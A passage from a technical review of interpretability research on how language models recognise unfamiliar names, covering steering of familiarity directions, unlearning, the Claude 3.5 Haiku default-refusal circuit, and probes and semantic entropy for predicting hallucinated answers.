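The low rescue scores complicate both accounts, because most of the earlier edit's effect reached the answer by other routes. Removing a signal at a single token can also understate its importance, since later layers may compensate. Che and Li tested this with a direction for refusing when instructed to refuse. Removing it at one token lowered refusals by 6 points, compared with 45 when they removed it at every layer and token. This may explain why Ferrando and colleagues found a large drop after editing weights throughout the model, while Che and Li found almost none after changing the same latent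 at the name.

### Dose and response in Gemma 4

Brzezinka tested a newer and larger model, Gemma-4-12B, on the well-known, obscure and fabricated Polish athletes from the first Bielik study. Among the largest models from the four families in the graded study, only Gemma-4-12B ever refused. Brzezinka computed the familiarity direction at layer 30 by subtracting the average vector for the other two groups from the average for the known athletes. The vectors come from the final prompt token, so they reflect the model's state after it has processed the whole question.

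During generation, Brzezinka added this direction to the vector $h$ at every position in that layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \,\frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\sqrt{3840}}\, d$$

Here 3,840 is the number of entries in the vector, $\lVert h \rVert$ is its length and $d$ has a length of 1. Since the square root of 3,840 is about 62, an $\alpha$ of 8 adds $d$ at about 13 per cent of the vector's length, and an $\alpha$ of −24 subtracts it at about 39 per cent. These changes are much smaller than the one in Gemma 2, where the added direction was about twice as long as the vector.

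| Athletes | Refusals without steering | Steered towards familiar ($\alpha$ = 8) | Steered towards unfamiliar ($\alpha$ = −24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Obscure real | 0.81 | 0.00 | – |
| Fabricated | 0.64 | 0.00 | – |

For known athletes, refusals rose steadily as the steering became stronger. Steering in the opposite direction cut the refusal rate for obscure and fabricated athletes combined from 0.73 to zero, and the model invented fluent biographies instead. The share of coherent answers about these athletes rose from 0.27 to 1.00. The results held when Brzezinka sampled five responses per question instead of always taking the most likely token.

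Steering with random directions of the same length never produced a refusal in Polish, but it garbled between 39 and 100 per cent of the responses, and all of them at the strengths where familiarity steering had its full effect. The comparison shows that disturbing the model is not enough to make it refuse. It is weaker evidence that familiarity in particular causes the refusals, since a model that writes nonsense can't refuse. A better control would be another meaningful direction that leaves the text readable, such as one for an athlete's nationality.

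Edits at every position make it hard to tell where the effect arises, because they change the vectors at the name, at the question words and at each word of the answer as the model writes it. The direction might therefore work mainly by making the model more or less likely to continue an answer it has begun. Editing only at the name, or only at the final prompt token, would show where the effect arises.

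The sample is also small, with 42 athletes in each group, so a refusal rate of 0.24 has a 95 per cent interval from 0.14 to 0.39. Brzezinka computed the direction from the same athletes used to test it, but a direction computed from only some of the athletes separated the rest about as well (an AUROC of 0.800 against 0.802), which suggests that the overlap is not a serious problem. A greater concern is that the direction may reflect popularity or spelling as well as the model's knowledge of the athletes.

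### Directions that control how a reply begins

Brzezinka found a second direction much later in the model, at layer 44, by comparing unfamiliar athletes that the model refused to describe with those it described anyway. It is largely distinct from the familiarity direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.14. Pushing against it cut the refusal rate for unfamiliar athletes from 0.73 to 0.36. Pushing along it raised the rate by at most 0.07, perhaps because refusals were already common, but it also had no effect on known athletes,. Steering with the familiarity direction could make the model refuse to describe a famous athlete, so the later direction seems to have a narrower role.

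The familiarity signal at the middle layers was hardly better than chance at predicting which unfamiliar athletes the model would refuse to describe, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Steering along the signal could still eliminate refusals for these athletes, although Brzezinka had expected no effect because the signal predicted refusals so poorly. A signal can predict poorly within a group and still have a strong effect when changed, for example because it hardly varies within that group.

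Kazei examined a late direction in the small model Qwen3-1.7B, at the final prompt token. A linear probe, a sparse autoencoder and direct optimisation gave three directions between 50 and 81 degrees apart. Pushing along any of them, by no more than the length of the vector, made the model begin most of its confabulated answers with the opening of a refusal, usually "As". Only about a third of these responses became refusals, and in the rest the model returned to answering the question.

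Kazei then forced the model to begin with the same opening words without changing any vector, and again about a third of the responses became refusals, so the push apparently did little more than select the first words. Pushing the other way turned refusals mostly into confabulations but left correct answers intact, so the direction does not seem to affect stored facts. In Gemma 2 2B, 30 to 40 per cent of the openings led to full refusals after a moderate push and 87 per cent after a very strong one. Recording only the first token could therefore greatly overstate how often a model declines.

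Kazei's results are more about refusals in general than about unfamiliar names. All 147 of Qwen's refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all those questions mention a year, so the model may have been responding to the date.

### Signals that detect unfamiliar names but do not steer

A signal can separate known from fabricated names almost perfectly and still be of little use for steering. Galeone and colleagues tried steering the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with several such signals. Amplifying their layer 22 latent for fabricated names by up to 50 times did not change refusals, and neither did switching off the 500 neurons in layer 15 that best separated the two groups. Layer 22 may be too late to affect recall, because the two heads that extract attributes are in layers 18 and 20.

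The difference between the average vectors for fabricated and real entities at the final prompt token detected fabricated entities perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less and fabricate more. Galeone and colleagues built a second direction from the output weights by contrasting cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" with confident ones such as "The". Adding this direction reduced fabrication from about 70 to 40 per cent on 100 questions about fabricated entities and caused no refusals on 50 questions about real ones. Because it directly promotes cautious first words, its success is weak evidence about how the model uses familiarity.

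Rotating the direction 15 degrees towards one that promotes refusals improved the results. The rotated direction still has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the original. On a harder set of questions, it produced refusals for 73 per cent of obviously invented names, such as "Karvistan". For plausible inventions, such as the "Treaty of Valmora", the rate rose from 13 to 60 per cent. The model wrongly refused only one of the 55 questions about real entities. A small change of direction can therefore have a large effect on behaviour while hardly changing what the direction detects.

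In Qwen3.6-27B, Vicentino found that steering with a single latent did not make refusals match the model's knowledge any better. Ablating 200 latents together (setting them to zero) had an effect 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than ablating random sets of 200, but a check of the answers showed that the model confabulated more. For known entities, wrong answers rose from 62 to 77 per cent and correct ones fell from 8 per cent to zero. The comparison with random sets therefore shows that the latents affect the answers, but not that changing them makes the model more reliable.

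An informal replication on the base version of Gemma 2 2B used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but are trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. Boosting 4,697 features that were active only in a prompt about Michael Jordan made "basketball" the top prediction for an invented person, Michael Batkin, raising its probability from 3.4 to 12.5 per cent. A stronger boost eliminated the effect. These features probably encode many facts about Jordan, so those facts could have caused the "basketball" prediction, rather than a general signal that the name is familiar.

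The same replication looked for that general signal in 106 features shared by Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but absent for invented names. Ablating them reduced the correct prediction by 1.8 per cent, compared with an average of 7 per cent for random features. The comparison is not fair, because the random sets were about five times as large, but it provides no evidence that a small group of shared features is essential for recalling facts about known people.

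### Training a model to treat a known person as unknown

Steering lasts only while someone edits the activations. Yamashita and colleagues instead changed the weights, so that a known person's name would produce the latent values of an unknown one. Their aim was unlearning, which means making a model lose particular knowledge, for example after a request to delete personal data. For each layer, they minimised the loss

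$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j \in K} \max(z_j + 1,\, 0) + \sum_{j \in U} \max(1 - z_j,\, 0)$$

where $K$ is the set of known latents, $U$ the set of unknown latents, and $z_j$ the value of latent $j$ at the last token of the name, before any threshold. If one known latent had a value of 3 and one unknown latent a value of −2, the loss would be 4 + 3 = 7. It reaches zero when every known latent is at −1 or below and every unknown latent is at 1 or above. Training then has nothing left to push, unlike methods that keep lowering the probability of certain text and can ruin the model's writing.

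The table shows accuracy on questions about the 100 people the models were meant to forget, so lower is better. Gradient ascent trains a model to make correct text about these people less likely. The third method, RMU, pushes the vector at the name's last token in a random direction.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 81.1% | 80.1% |
| Gradient ascent, best version | 65.5% | 71.6% |
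| Random direction at the last token | 56.9% | 75.1% |
| Known and unknown latents | 46.8% | 57.1% |

Each method was stopped before accuracy on other knowledge fell by more than 10 per cent. In Llama, pushing the name's vector in a random direction produced about 70 per cent of the full drop. Much of the forgetting in Llama may therefore come from disrupting the vector in any way. In Gemma, the random push produced only about a fifth of the drop, which is better evidence that the latents themselves matter.

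Yamashita and colleagues also looked inside Llama after training it until it answered as few questions about the person as possible. After gradient ascent, the vector at the name still favoured about as many words related to the person as before, so the model had stopped giving the facts without losing them from that vector. The known latents had become less active, but the unknown latents had not become more active. After training on the latents, the related words largely disappeared from the middle and upper layers. This training therefore changed both the familiarity signal and the attributes stored at the name, but a change to the weights can affect both without one causing the other.

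After unlearning, Llama still answered 56.3 per cent of the questions correctly when they used adversarial prompts designed to extract the facts, compared with 82.4 per cent before. The benchmark checks only whether the response contains the right answer, so a refusal and an invented fact about the person score the same.

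## How a familiar name switches off refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Steering can show that a direction affects refusal without showing how a model normally gets from a name to a refusal. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced part of that process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used the name Michael Batkin as their example of an unknown person. The model continued the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball" and a short description of the game. When asked in a chat which sport he plays, it declined to answer because it had no definitive record of him.

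The model had the same weights both times, so the chat format must account for most of the difference. In ordinary text, a sentence like this usually ends with a sport, so a model that only continues text has to guess one. Fine-tuning teaches the model to avoid such guesses when it writes as the assistant. Lindsey and colleagues looked for the circuit that prevents them.

### What an attribution graph describes

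An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps that lead to one output token on one prompt. It describes a replacement model, in which the features of a cross-layer transcoder replace the original MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features. Error terms make up for whatever it fails to reproduce on the prompt, and the attention patterns are copied from Haiku. The graph is therefore a hypothesis about how Haiku works, which researchers have to test by changing features in Haiku itself.

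Within the graph, each feature's input is a simple sum, as Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to feature $t$. A negative connection inhibits $t$, which stays inactive if the sum is below its threshold. The researchers group features with similar meanings by hand, so a label such as "can't answer" covers several features and reflects the researchers' interpretation of the texts that activate them.

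Because the graph takes the attention patterns as given, it can't show why an attention head attends to one word more than another. In Gemma, the known and unknown entity latents change how strongly attention heads attend to the name. If Haiku has a similar mechanism, this method would miss it.

### Refusal by default

For the Batkin question, Lindsey and colleagues traced the graph back from the first token of the refusal, which the model predicts at the final prompt token. One group of features responds to the mention of sport and promotes the names of sports. A competing path runs through the "can't answer" features, which in other texts fire when the assistant questions a request's premise or lacks the information to respond.

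The "can't answer" features receive positive input directly from features that fire on chat prompts in general. Lindsey and colleagues describe refusal as the default because the chat format alone pushes the model towards declining. A group of "unknown name" features adds to this push. The tokens of Batkin's name and a general feature for first names activate this group, so it too seems to be on by default whenever a name appears.

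An "unknown name" feature of this kind can respond to names in general and stay active unless recognition suppresses it, so it does not need to detect that anything is missing. If the unknown entity latent in Gemma works the same way, that would explain how a model can have a signal for unfamiliarity without having learned what unfamiliar names have in common.

When asked about Michael Jordan, the model answers "Basketball", and the "can't answer" features are weak or inactive. An attribution graph normally leaves out inactive features, which makes suppression hard to see. The team got around this by comparing the Jordan and Batkin prompts and examining features active on at least one of them, as Ameisen and colleagues describe. Features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group.

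The features for Jordan also promote "basketball" by a separate path, and the word "sport" in the question makes all sports more likely. So the model retrieves the answer and switches off the refusal through at least partly separate processes, although both start from the same name.

A small invented model shows how the parts fit together. Let $k$ be the strength of the "known answer" features and $u$ the strength of the "unknown name" features. Suppose a name contributes 2 to $u$ by default, the chat format contributes 3 to "can't answer", and the known features inhibit both:

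$$u = \max(0,\; 2 - k), \qquad c = \max(0,\; 3 + u - k)$$

The model declines whenever $c$, the strength of "can't answer", is above zero. Batkin has $k = 0$, so $u = 2$ and $c = 5$, and the model declines. If Jordan has $k = 6$, then $u = 0$ and the sum for "can't answer" is $3 + 0 - 6 = -3$, so the model can answer.

### Changing the features in both directions

To test the circuit, Lindsey and colleagues raised Haiku's "known answer" and "known entity" features on the Batkin prompt. This suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model named an apparently random sport, in some cases chess. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that such changes made the model give chess as Batkin's game "quite consistently".

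The opposite experiment gave a weaker result. Inhibiting the "known answer" features on the Jordan prompt sometimes made the model reply with a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". The prompt required a one-word answer, which left little room for a normal refusal. These replies suggest uncertainty, but they are less explicit than the explanation the model gave about Batkin.

Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt was not enough to make Haiku refuse. The invented model shows how this could be compatible with the circuit. The known features inhibit "can't answer" directly, so adding back the push from an unfamiliar name may not overcome them. For example, if $u$ is forced up to 2 while $k$ stays at 6, the sum for "can't answer" is $3 + 2 - 6 = -1$, and the model still answers.

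Lindsey and colleagues infer that the features and connections they found are only part of the mechanism, partly because most of the interventions had to be very strong compared with the features' natural activations. The published steering in Gemma 2 2B had the same problem, as Che and Li's test with natural values showed. Lindsey and colleagues don't report a comparable test in Haiku, so how much the circuit usually contributes is unknown.

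The team's way of running such tests also favours positive results. Ameisen and colleagues say they typically change several features at once, try the intervention at different layers and use the layer with the largest effect. In broader checks of the method, a graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. One layer after a change, the replacement model responded much like the original model, but the differences grew over later layers. A connection between neighbouring features is therefore more trustworthy than a long chain from a name to the first word of a reply.

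The interventions support the claim that these features can switch refusal on and off, but they are weaker evidence that this circuit accounts for most of Haiku's refusals. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried and that the published cases are successes, so four questions about four people can't show how often the circuit operates.

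### A wrong answer about Andrej Karpathy

The same circuit may explain an error that the model made without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", one of the most famous papers in the field, which Karpathy did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the Haiku study, the model declined to answer.

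The graph for Batson resembled the one for Batkin. Features for the assistant and two features for unknown names activated the "can't answer" group, and none of the "known answer" features identified earlier were active. When Lindsey and colleagues artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model invented a paper, and stronger interventions had a larger effect.

For Karpathy, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. They inhibited the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features. When the researchers substantially suppressed the "known" features, the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually refused.

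In the invented model, Karpathy might have $k = 4$. The sum for "can't answer" would be $3 + 0 - 4 = -1$, so refusal would be fully off, as it is for Jordan. Reducing $k$ to 1 would raise $u$ to 1 and $c$ to 3, and the model would decline to answer. Because of the threshold, partial recognition can have the same effect on refusal as full recognition, even though the model has fewer facts about the person.

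Recognising a name can itself cause an error. The model usually has more facts stored about a familiar name, so recognition is a reasonable basis for deciding to answer, but it doesn't guarantee that the model has the fact in question. The default refusal stays on for an unknown researcher, so a missing fact does no harm. But recognising Karpathy's name turns the refusal off without supplying a correct paper title, and what the model has learned about his field makes its guess more convincing. A high familiarity signal would then accompany a false answer that a lower signal might have prevented.

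The prompt asked for "one paper written by Andrej Karpathy", so Haiku had already processed the request for a paper when it reached the last token of his name. Unlike the KEEN probe, which uses only the name, Haiku also had the question, yet it still failed to decline. But the published account groups features in a way that doesn't isolate the last token of the name, so it remains unclear whether the decision to answer depends on the vector there or on later tokens.

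Anthropic's summary for general readers describes such errors as cases where the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. In the Karpathy example, however, the model evidently associated him with deep learning. He is better described as a half-known subject, like the names that Ferrando and colleagues left out of their search.

It is also possible that Haiku had learned the title of a paper Karpathy did write but selected the wrong one. The intervention shows that weaker recognition would have led Haiku to refuse instead of answering falsely, but not that Haiku lacked the right answer. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether the mechanism reflects any deeper awareness of what the model knows or is just a plausible guess based on the name. Measuring how often recognition leads to such errors would require many more questions about familiar people.

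### Looking for default refusal in other models

Other researchers can't repeat the experiments on Haiku because Anthropic has not released its weights. They have tested parts of the account in open models, mostly with different methods.

Models without chat training show no sign of default refusal. In *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, the transcoder replication on the base version of Gemma 2 2B, the most likely sport for Batkin was "golf", at 12.1 per cent. This resembles Haiku's "Pickleball" and fits the view that fine-tuning adds the refusal.

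Galeone and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B more directly. They measured how far the vector at the final prompt token points along their direction for cautious openings. In the base version, questions about real entities scored 23.2 higher than questions about fabricated ones, the opposite of what we would expect from a model that declines when it lacks information. In the chat version, questions about fabricated entities scored 49.8 higher. Chat training therefore changed where names fall along an existing direction, which is consistent with the idea that fine-tuning connects unfamiliar names to refusal. But the chat model still fabricated most of its answers about invented entities, so any default refusal in it must be weak.

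Chat models differ widely in how often they refuse. In the same study, Llama 3.2 1B declined every question about a fabricated entity, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B declined about 40 per cent. On PopQA questions, Kazei found that Llama 3.2 3B refused 62.9 per cent of the time and a Qwen3 model 1.7 per cent.

A high refusal rate isn't enough to show that a model refuses by default, as Haiku does. Recognizing a name could switch off a default refusal, or an unfamiliar name could trigger a refusal in a model that answers by default. In either case, the model would refuse a question about Batkin and answer one about Jordan. Steering along a single familiarity direction can't distinguish the two mechanisms either, because reducing familiarity and adding unfamiliarity are the same change to the vector. Researchers would have to find the connections inside the model, as Lindsey and colleagues tried to do with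 the positive input from the chat format and the inhibition from known names.

In all four chat models that Galeone and colleagues studied, the direction used to detect fabricated entities is nearly perpendicular to the one that promotes refusal. They conclude that detecting an unknown entity and acting on it are separate processes. But an MLP can read one direction and write along another, so a circuit like Haiku's could still link the two. Llama 3.2 1B must have some such link, since it answers questions about real entities and refuses those about fabricated ones.

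Other work supports the idea that refusals with different causes pass through a shared stage. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, studied Qwen3-4B with pairs of questions that differ only in the entity, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote the invented novel *Starlight Reverie*. They took the difference between the two groups' average vectors at the final prompt token to get a direction for missing knowledge, and did the same for ambiguous questions and harmful requests. Adding the missing-knowledge direction in the middle layers made the model decline more often, including on some questions about real entities. Subtracting it made the model decline less often, and random vectors had no effect.

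Each of the three directions also affected the other two kinds of refusal, so they share a component. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) finds a shared commitment to refuse, and features specific to each type emerge sharply in the final layers. In Haiku, the "can't answer" features respond to more than unfamiliar names, which suggests that a name is one of several inputs to a more general decision. Neither study tests whether that decision is on by default.

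The results that are hardest to reconcile with default refusal come from Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. They studied ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from five families. At the final prompt token, they compared the highest logit among tokens that begin an answer with the highest among tokens that begin an admission of ignorance:

$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

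A positive $\Delta$ means that the model leans towards answering, and the sign of $\Delta$ matched what the model did in 97.6 per cent of cases. The researchers split $\Delta$ into contributions from individual attention heads and MLPs. Even on questions that the models declined, these contributions favoured answering through the first 80 per cent of the layers. The later layers pushed towards abstaining, but on 27 per cent of unanswerable questions this push was too weak to change the outcome.

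Refusal in these models looks like a late correction to a tendency to answer. This doesn't strictly contradict the Haiku circuit, where "default" means that the chat format activates the refusal features unless something inhibits them. Those features could still be in late layers. Also, few of the questions would have depended on whether the model recognised a name, because some had no definite answer and others came with passages that lacked the necessary information. Even so, a strong default refusal should probably have shown up earlier in at least some of the ten models.

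Nguyen and colleagues found an imbalance like Haiku's. Tenfold amplification of the components that favour answering almost eliminated unnecessary refusals, but even thousandfold amplification of those that favour abstaining left the model answering many unanswerable questions. In Haiku, raising the "known answer" features was enough to make the model invent a sport for Batkin, while raising the "unknown name" features could not stop it from answering about Jordan.

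## How well the signal predicts wrong answers

Researchers have tested whether familiarity signals can distinguish known names from invented ones, and whether they can predict that the model's answer will be wrong. Researchers describe both as detecting hallucinations, so readers can easily mistake a result about the first for a result about the second.

Suppose a score ranks each of 100 known names above each of 100 invented ones, so its AUROC for the first target is 1.0. The model gives wrong answers about all the invented names and half of the known ones. Among the known names, the score has nothing to do with which answers are wrong. Of the 150 wrong answers, 100 concern invented names, and the score separates all of these from the right answers. For the other 50 it does no better than a coin toss. If $w$ is the share of wrong answers that concern invented names, then

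$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{wrong v. right}} = w \times 1 + (1 - w) \times 0.5$$

which comes to 0.83 here. The same score looks much worse when fewer of the names are invented.

| Names in the test | Known v. invented | Wrong v. right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 known, 100 invented | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 100 known, 10 invented | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 100 known, none invented | – | 0.50 |

An AUROC for wrong answers therefore means little without the mix of names behind it.

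### Familiarity and accuracy on the same athletes

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* measures both targets on the same 42 well-known athletes. Brzezinka sampled five one-sentence answers about each athlete, and another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether they were correct. Under both a strict rule and a softer one, an athlete counted as fully correct only if all five answers passed. The softer rule allowed omissions and answers that hit the length limit, but not invented major achievements.

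The table's second column gives the AUROC of a linear probe for separating known from fabricated athletes. The last column gives the AUROC of probes that Brzezinka trained to separate known athletes the model got wrong from ones it got right. Both readings come from the final prompt token.

| Bielik model | Known v. fabricated | Fully correct, strict rule | Fully correct, softer rule | Wrong v. right, known athletes |
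|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.991 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 | 0.58 to 0.82 |
| 4.5B | 1.000 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 | 0.76 to 0.81 |
| 7B | 0.990 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 | 0.71 to 0.90 |
| 11B | 0.997 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 | 0.93 |

Familiarity is near its maximum at every model size, while accuracy rises steeply as models get larger. When small models failed, they usually identified the person correctly but added something false, such as a world title that Robert Lewandowski never won.

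Part of this contrast comes from the scoring. Famous and invented names are easy to tell apart and an AUROC cannot exceed 1.0, so familiarity might also improve with size without a visible change in the score. The strict rule can also fail models that usually answer correctly. A model with an 80 per cent chance of answering correctly about an athlete would get all five answers right only about a third of the time. Under the softer rule, which requires three correct answers out of five, the counts are 19, 36, 34 and 41. Accuracy still rises with size, but the 1.5B model is right about nearly half of the athletes and the 11B model about all but one.

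The figures in the last column are less reliable than they look. Brzezinka tried three definitions of a correct athlete under the softer rule, requiring three, four or five correct answers. The table includes only the eight of the twelve combinations of model and definition that had at least eight athletes in each class. In three of those eight, the probe scored below what the same search over layers achieved after one random shuffle of the labels. The results also varied with the definition more than they should for a stable signal of accuracy. In the 7B model, the AUROC was 0.71 with five correct answers required (best layer 2), 0.90 with four (layer 3) and 0.77 with three (layer 21).

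A single shuffle is also too lenient a test. With 84 names, 1,000 shuffles gave a 95th-percentile AUROC of 0.72 to 0.74, and here there are only 42 names, often unevenly divided. If the margin above 0.5 grows in proportion to the AUROC's standard error, the proper floors would be roughly 0.82 to 0.92. Only the 0.90 in the 7B model and the 0.93 in the 11B model would exceed their own floors, and neither by much. Brzezinka calls the 11B result suggestive, which seems right. The dispersion measures did no better, with AUROCs from 0.68 to 0.78 in the same eight cases.

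### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023, is based on the answers themselves. The researcher samples several answers to one question, groups those with the same meaning, and computes

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. Five answers that all give Kraków as a player's birthplace have a semantic entropy of 0. If three say Kraków and the other two name two further cities, it is 0.95 with natural logarithms, and five different cities give 1.61. The assumption is that a model with no stored fact will invent something different each time. An error that the model repeats every time also gives 0, so the method misses it.

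Semantic entropy, computed from five sampled answers per athlete, separated wrong from right answers in the Bielik models with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.87. Brzezinka concludes that it predicts errors better than the activation measures do. It requires generating five answers and calling another model to group them, whereas a probe needs one pass over the question.

But the comparison is uneven, because the semantic entropy figures cover all 126 athletes, including the 84 obscure and fabricated ones, while the probe figures cover only the 42 known ones. Every answer about the 84 probably counts as wrong. If so, the formula above shows how well a perfect familiarity score would do on all 126 without any information about which known athletes the model gets wrong.

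| Bielik model | Semantic entropy | Perfect familiarity score, no information about accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5B | 0.776 | 0.84 |
| 7B | 0.829 | 0.86 |
| 11B | 0.872 | 0.89 |

Semantic entropy's scores could therefore come largely from detecting unfamiliar names. The figure for the 4.5B model is also based on only two athletes about whom the model answered correctly. A fair comparison would test both methods on the same names.

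### Real names from obscure to famous

Brzezinka's graded study tested the largest model from each of four families on 240 real entities, spread evenly over ten bands of popularity. An entity counted as correct if the judge passed at least three of five sampled answers. The probe read the final prompt token. Brzezinka had trained it on other entities to recognise real names, without accuracy labels. The number of correct entities for Bielik is calculated from its overall error rate.

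| Model | Correct entities | Familiarity probe (95% interval) | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 51 of 240 | 0.76 (0.70 to 0.83) | 0.81 |
| PLLuM 12B | 25 of 240 | 0.72 (0.62 to 0.81) | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 14B | 7 of 240 | 0.91 (0.80 to 0.99) | 0.81 |
| Gemma-4 12B | Includes refusals | 0.41 (0.34 to 0.48) | 0.76 |

The Bielik result is the most informative. It shows that a familiarity signal can correctly rank a real entity the model gets wrong against one it gets right about three times in four. That is close to the 72 per cent implied by KEEN's correlation with accuracy, although KEEN read the last token of the name and predicted a graded score.

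The AUROC of 0.91 for Qwen3 needs more caution, because the model was wrong about nearly every entity in this test and right about only seven. Each of those seven accounts for a seventh of the AUROC, so moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the result by 0.14. The probe may have done little more than pick out a few very famous names.

For Gemma-4, the signal seems to be reversed because answers about unfamiliar names tended to be labelled correct. Gemma-4 declined in 533 of 1,200 answers about real entities, mostly unfamiliar ones, and the judge marked about 88 per cent of explicit refusals as factually correct. Among the 149 entities that Gemma-4 did answer questions about, only 13 had mostly correct answers, too few for a reliable AUROC. The same labels probably make semantic entropy look like a better predictor than it is, since five refusals all mean the same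 thing and give an entropy of 0. A second judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with the first on about 90 per cent of a sample of answers but was far less likely to mark a refusal as correct.

Semantic entropy was more consistent than the probe across the models, but the difference between the best and second-best method was not statistically clear for any model. Brzezinka's reimplementations of three detectors that use the model's activations while it answers had AUROCs from 0.23 to 0.86. On this evidence, waiting for the answer helps somewhat with errors about real names, but a single pass over the question already provides much of the information.

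Popularity must explain part of the probe's success. Bielik 11B answered 6 per cent of questions correctly in the least popular band and 68 per cent in the most popular, so any signal that tracks popularity would predict its errors to some degree.

### An uncertainty latent at the end of the instruction

Ferrando and colleagues looked for a latent that directly predicts wrong answers in Gemma 2B IT, using a sparse autoencoder for layer 13 of the model's 18 layers. They asked the model about attributes of the movies, cities and songs in their dataset, left out the questions it refused, and labelled the remaining answers right or wrong. They excluded basketball players because the model refused almost every question about them.

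This search used the strength of each latent's activation, whereas their search for known and unknown entity latents used only whether a latent fired. For every latent, Ferrando and colleagues computed a t-statistic:

$$t = \frac{\mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{right}}^2 / n_{\text{right}} + \sigma_{\text{wrong}}^2 / n_{\text{wrong}}}}$$

Here $\mu$, $\sigma$ and $n$ are the mean activation, its standard deviation and the number of questions in each group. A large value means the average activation differs between the groups by far more than chance would produce. As before, they ranked latents by their worst result across entity types, so the top latent had to do well on movies, cities and songs alike.

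The selected latent predicted wrong answers on the test questions with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it fires on statements that something is undisclosed or undecided, such as a fire whose cause is under investigation or a game whose platforms haven't been announced. It also raises the probability of words related to things being unknown, so it seems to be more a general representation of missing information than a detector of unfamiliar names.

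Ferrando and colleagues read this latent at the end of the instruction, at the token "model" in Gemma's chat template, so it is not a familiarity signal at the name. By then Gemma has also processed which attribute the question asks for, and a city's country is much easier to get right than its elevation. The 0.73 also covers well-known and obscure entities together, so part of it may come from telling the two apart, which is easier than predicting wrong answers.

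### Predictors that use the whole question

Other researchers train probes to predict errors from the whole question, without focusing on names. For *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query* (2024), Ji, Chen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B tasks from 15 categories, including question answering, summarisation and translation, drawn from more than 700 datasets. A small neural network trained on the vector at the last token of the query predicted whether the response would contain a hallucination with 84 per cent accuracy on average. Accuracy was 74 per cent on dialogue, 77 per cent on translation and 96 per cent on converting numbers. When the researchers asked the model whether it could respond accurately, it nearly always answered yes.

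These are accuracies, which are not on the same scale as AUROCs, and the labeling made the task easier. Ji and colleagues combined three automatic measures of how well a response matched a reference and labeled the response only when all three agreed, which excluded borderline cases. Many of the tasks also supply a source text, so errors on them have little to do with what the model remembers about a name.

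Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues (2025) tested factual recall more directly. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* reports that they trained linear probes on the question alone to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Brzezinka presents the Bielik probe as a replication of this result, but its near-perfect scores are for detecting familiarity, not for predicting correct answers.

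In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026), a linear classifier separates questions a model knows from questions it got wrong in all eight attempts. Before the model answered, the classifier's AUROC was 0.953 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.923 in Gemma-4 12B and 0.890 in Gemma-4 31B. It is unclear why the score falls as the models get larger. Question length and popularity each scored no higher than 0.60, so they do not explain the result. The test excludes questions that a model gets right only some of the time. These are the hardest to predict, and leaving them out has a large effect on such results.

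Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, include those intermediate cases in the training target. They sampled ten answers per question and trained the probe to predict the share that were wrong, which they call a soft target. A model that answers a question correctly six times in ten has a 40 per cent risk of error, but a label based on one answer records only "right" or "wrong".

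Their probe also draws on every token of the prompt. It learns a vector $q$ that gives each position $j$ a weight $\alpha_j$, averages the vectors $h_j$ with those weights, and turns the result into a risk:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot h_j)}{\sum_k \exp(q \cdot h_k)}, \qquad \text{risk} = \sigma\Big(w \cdot \sum_j \alpha_j h_j + b\Big)$$

The probe could therefore weight the last token of a name heavily if that position were useful. The table shows the range of AUROCs across five models of up to 9 billion parameters. The first three result columns use only the prompt, and the last uses the answer.

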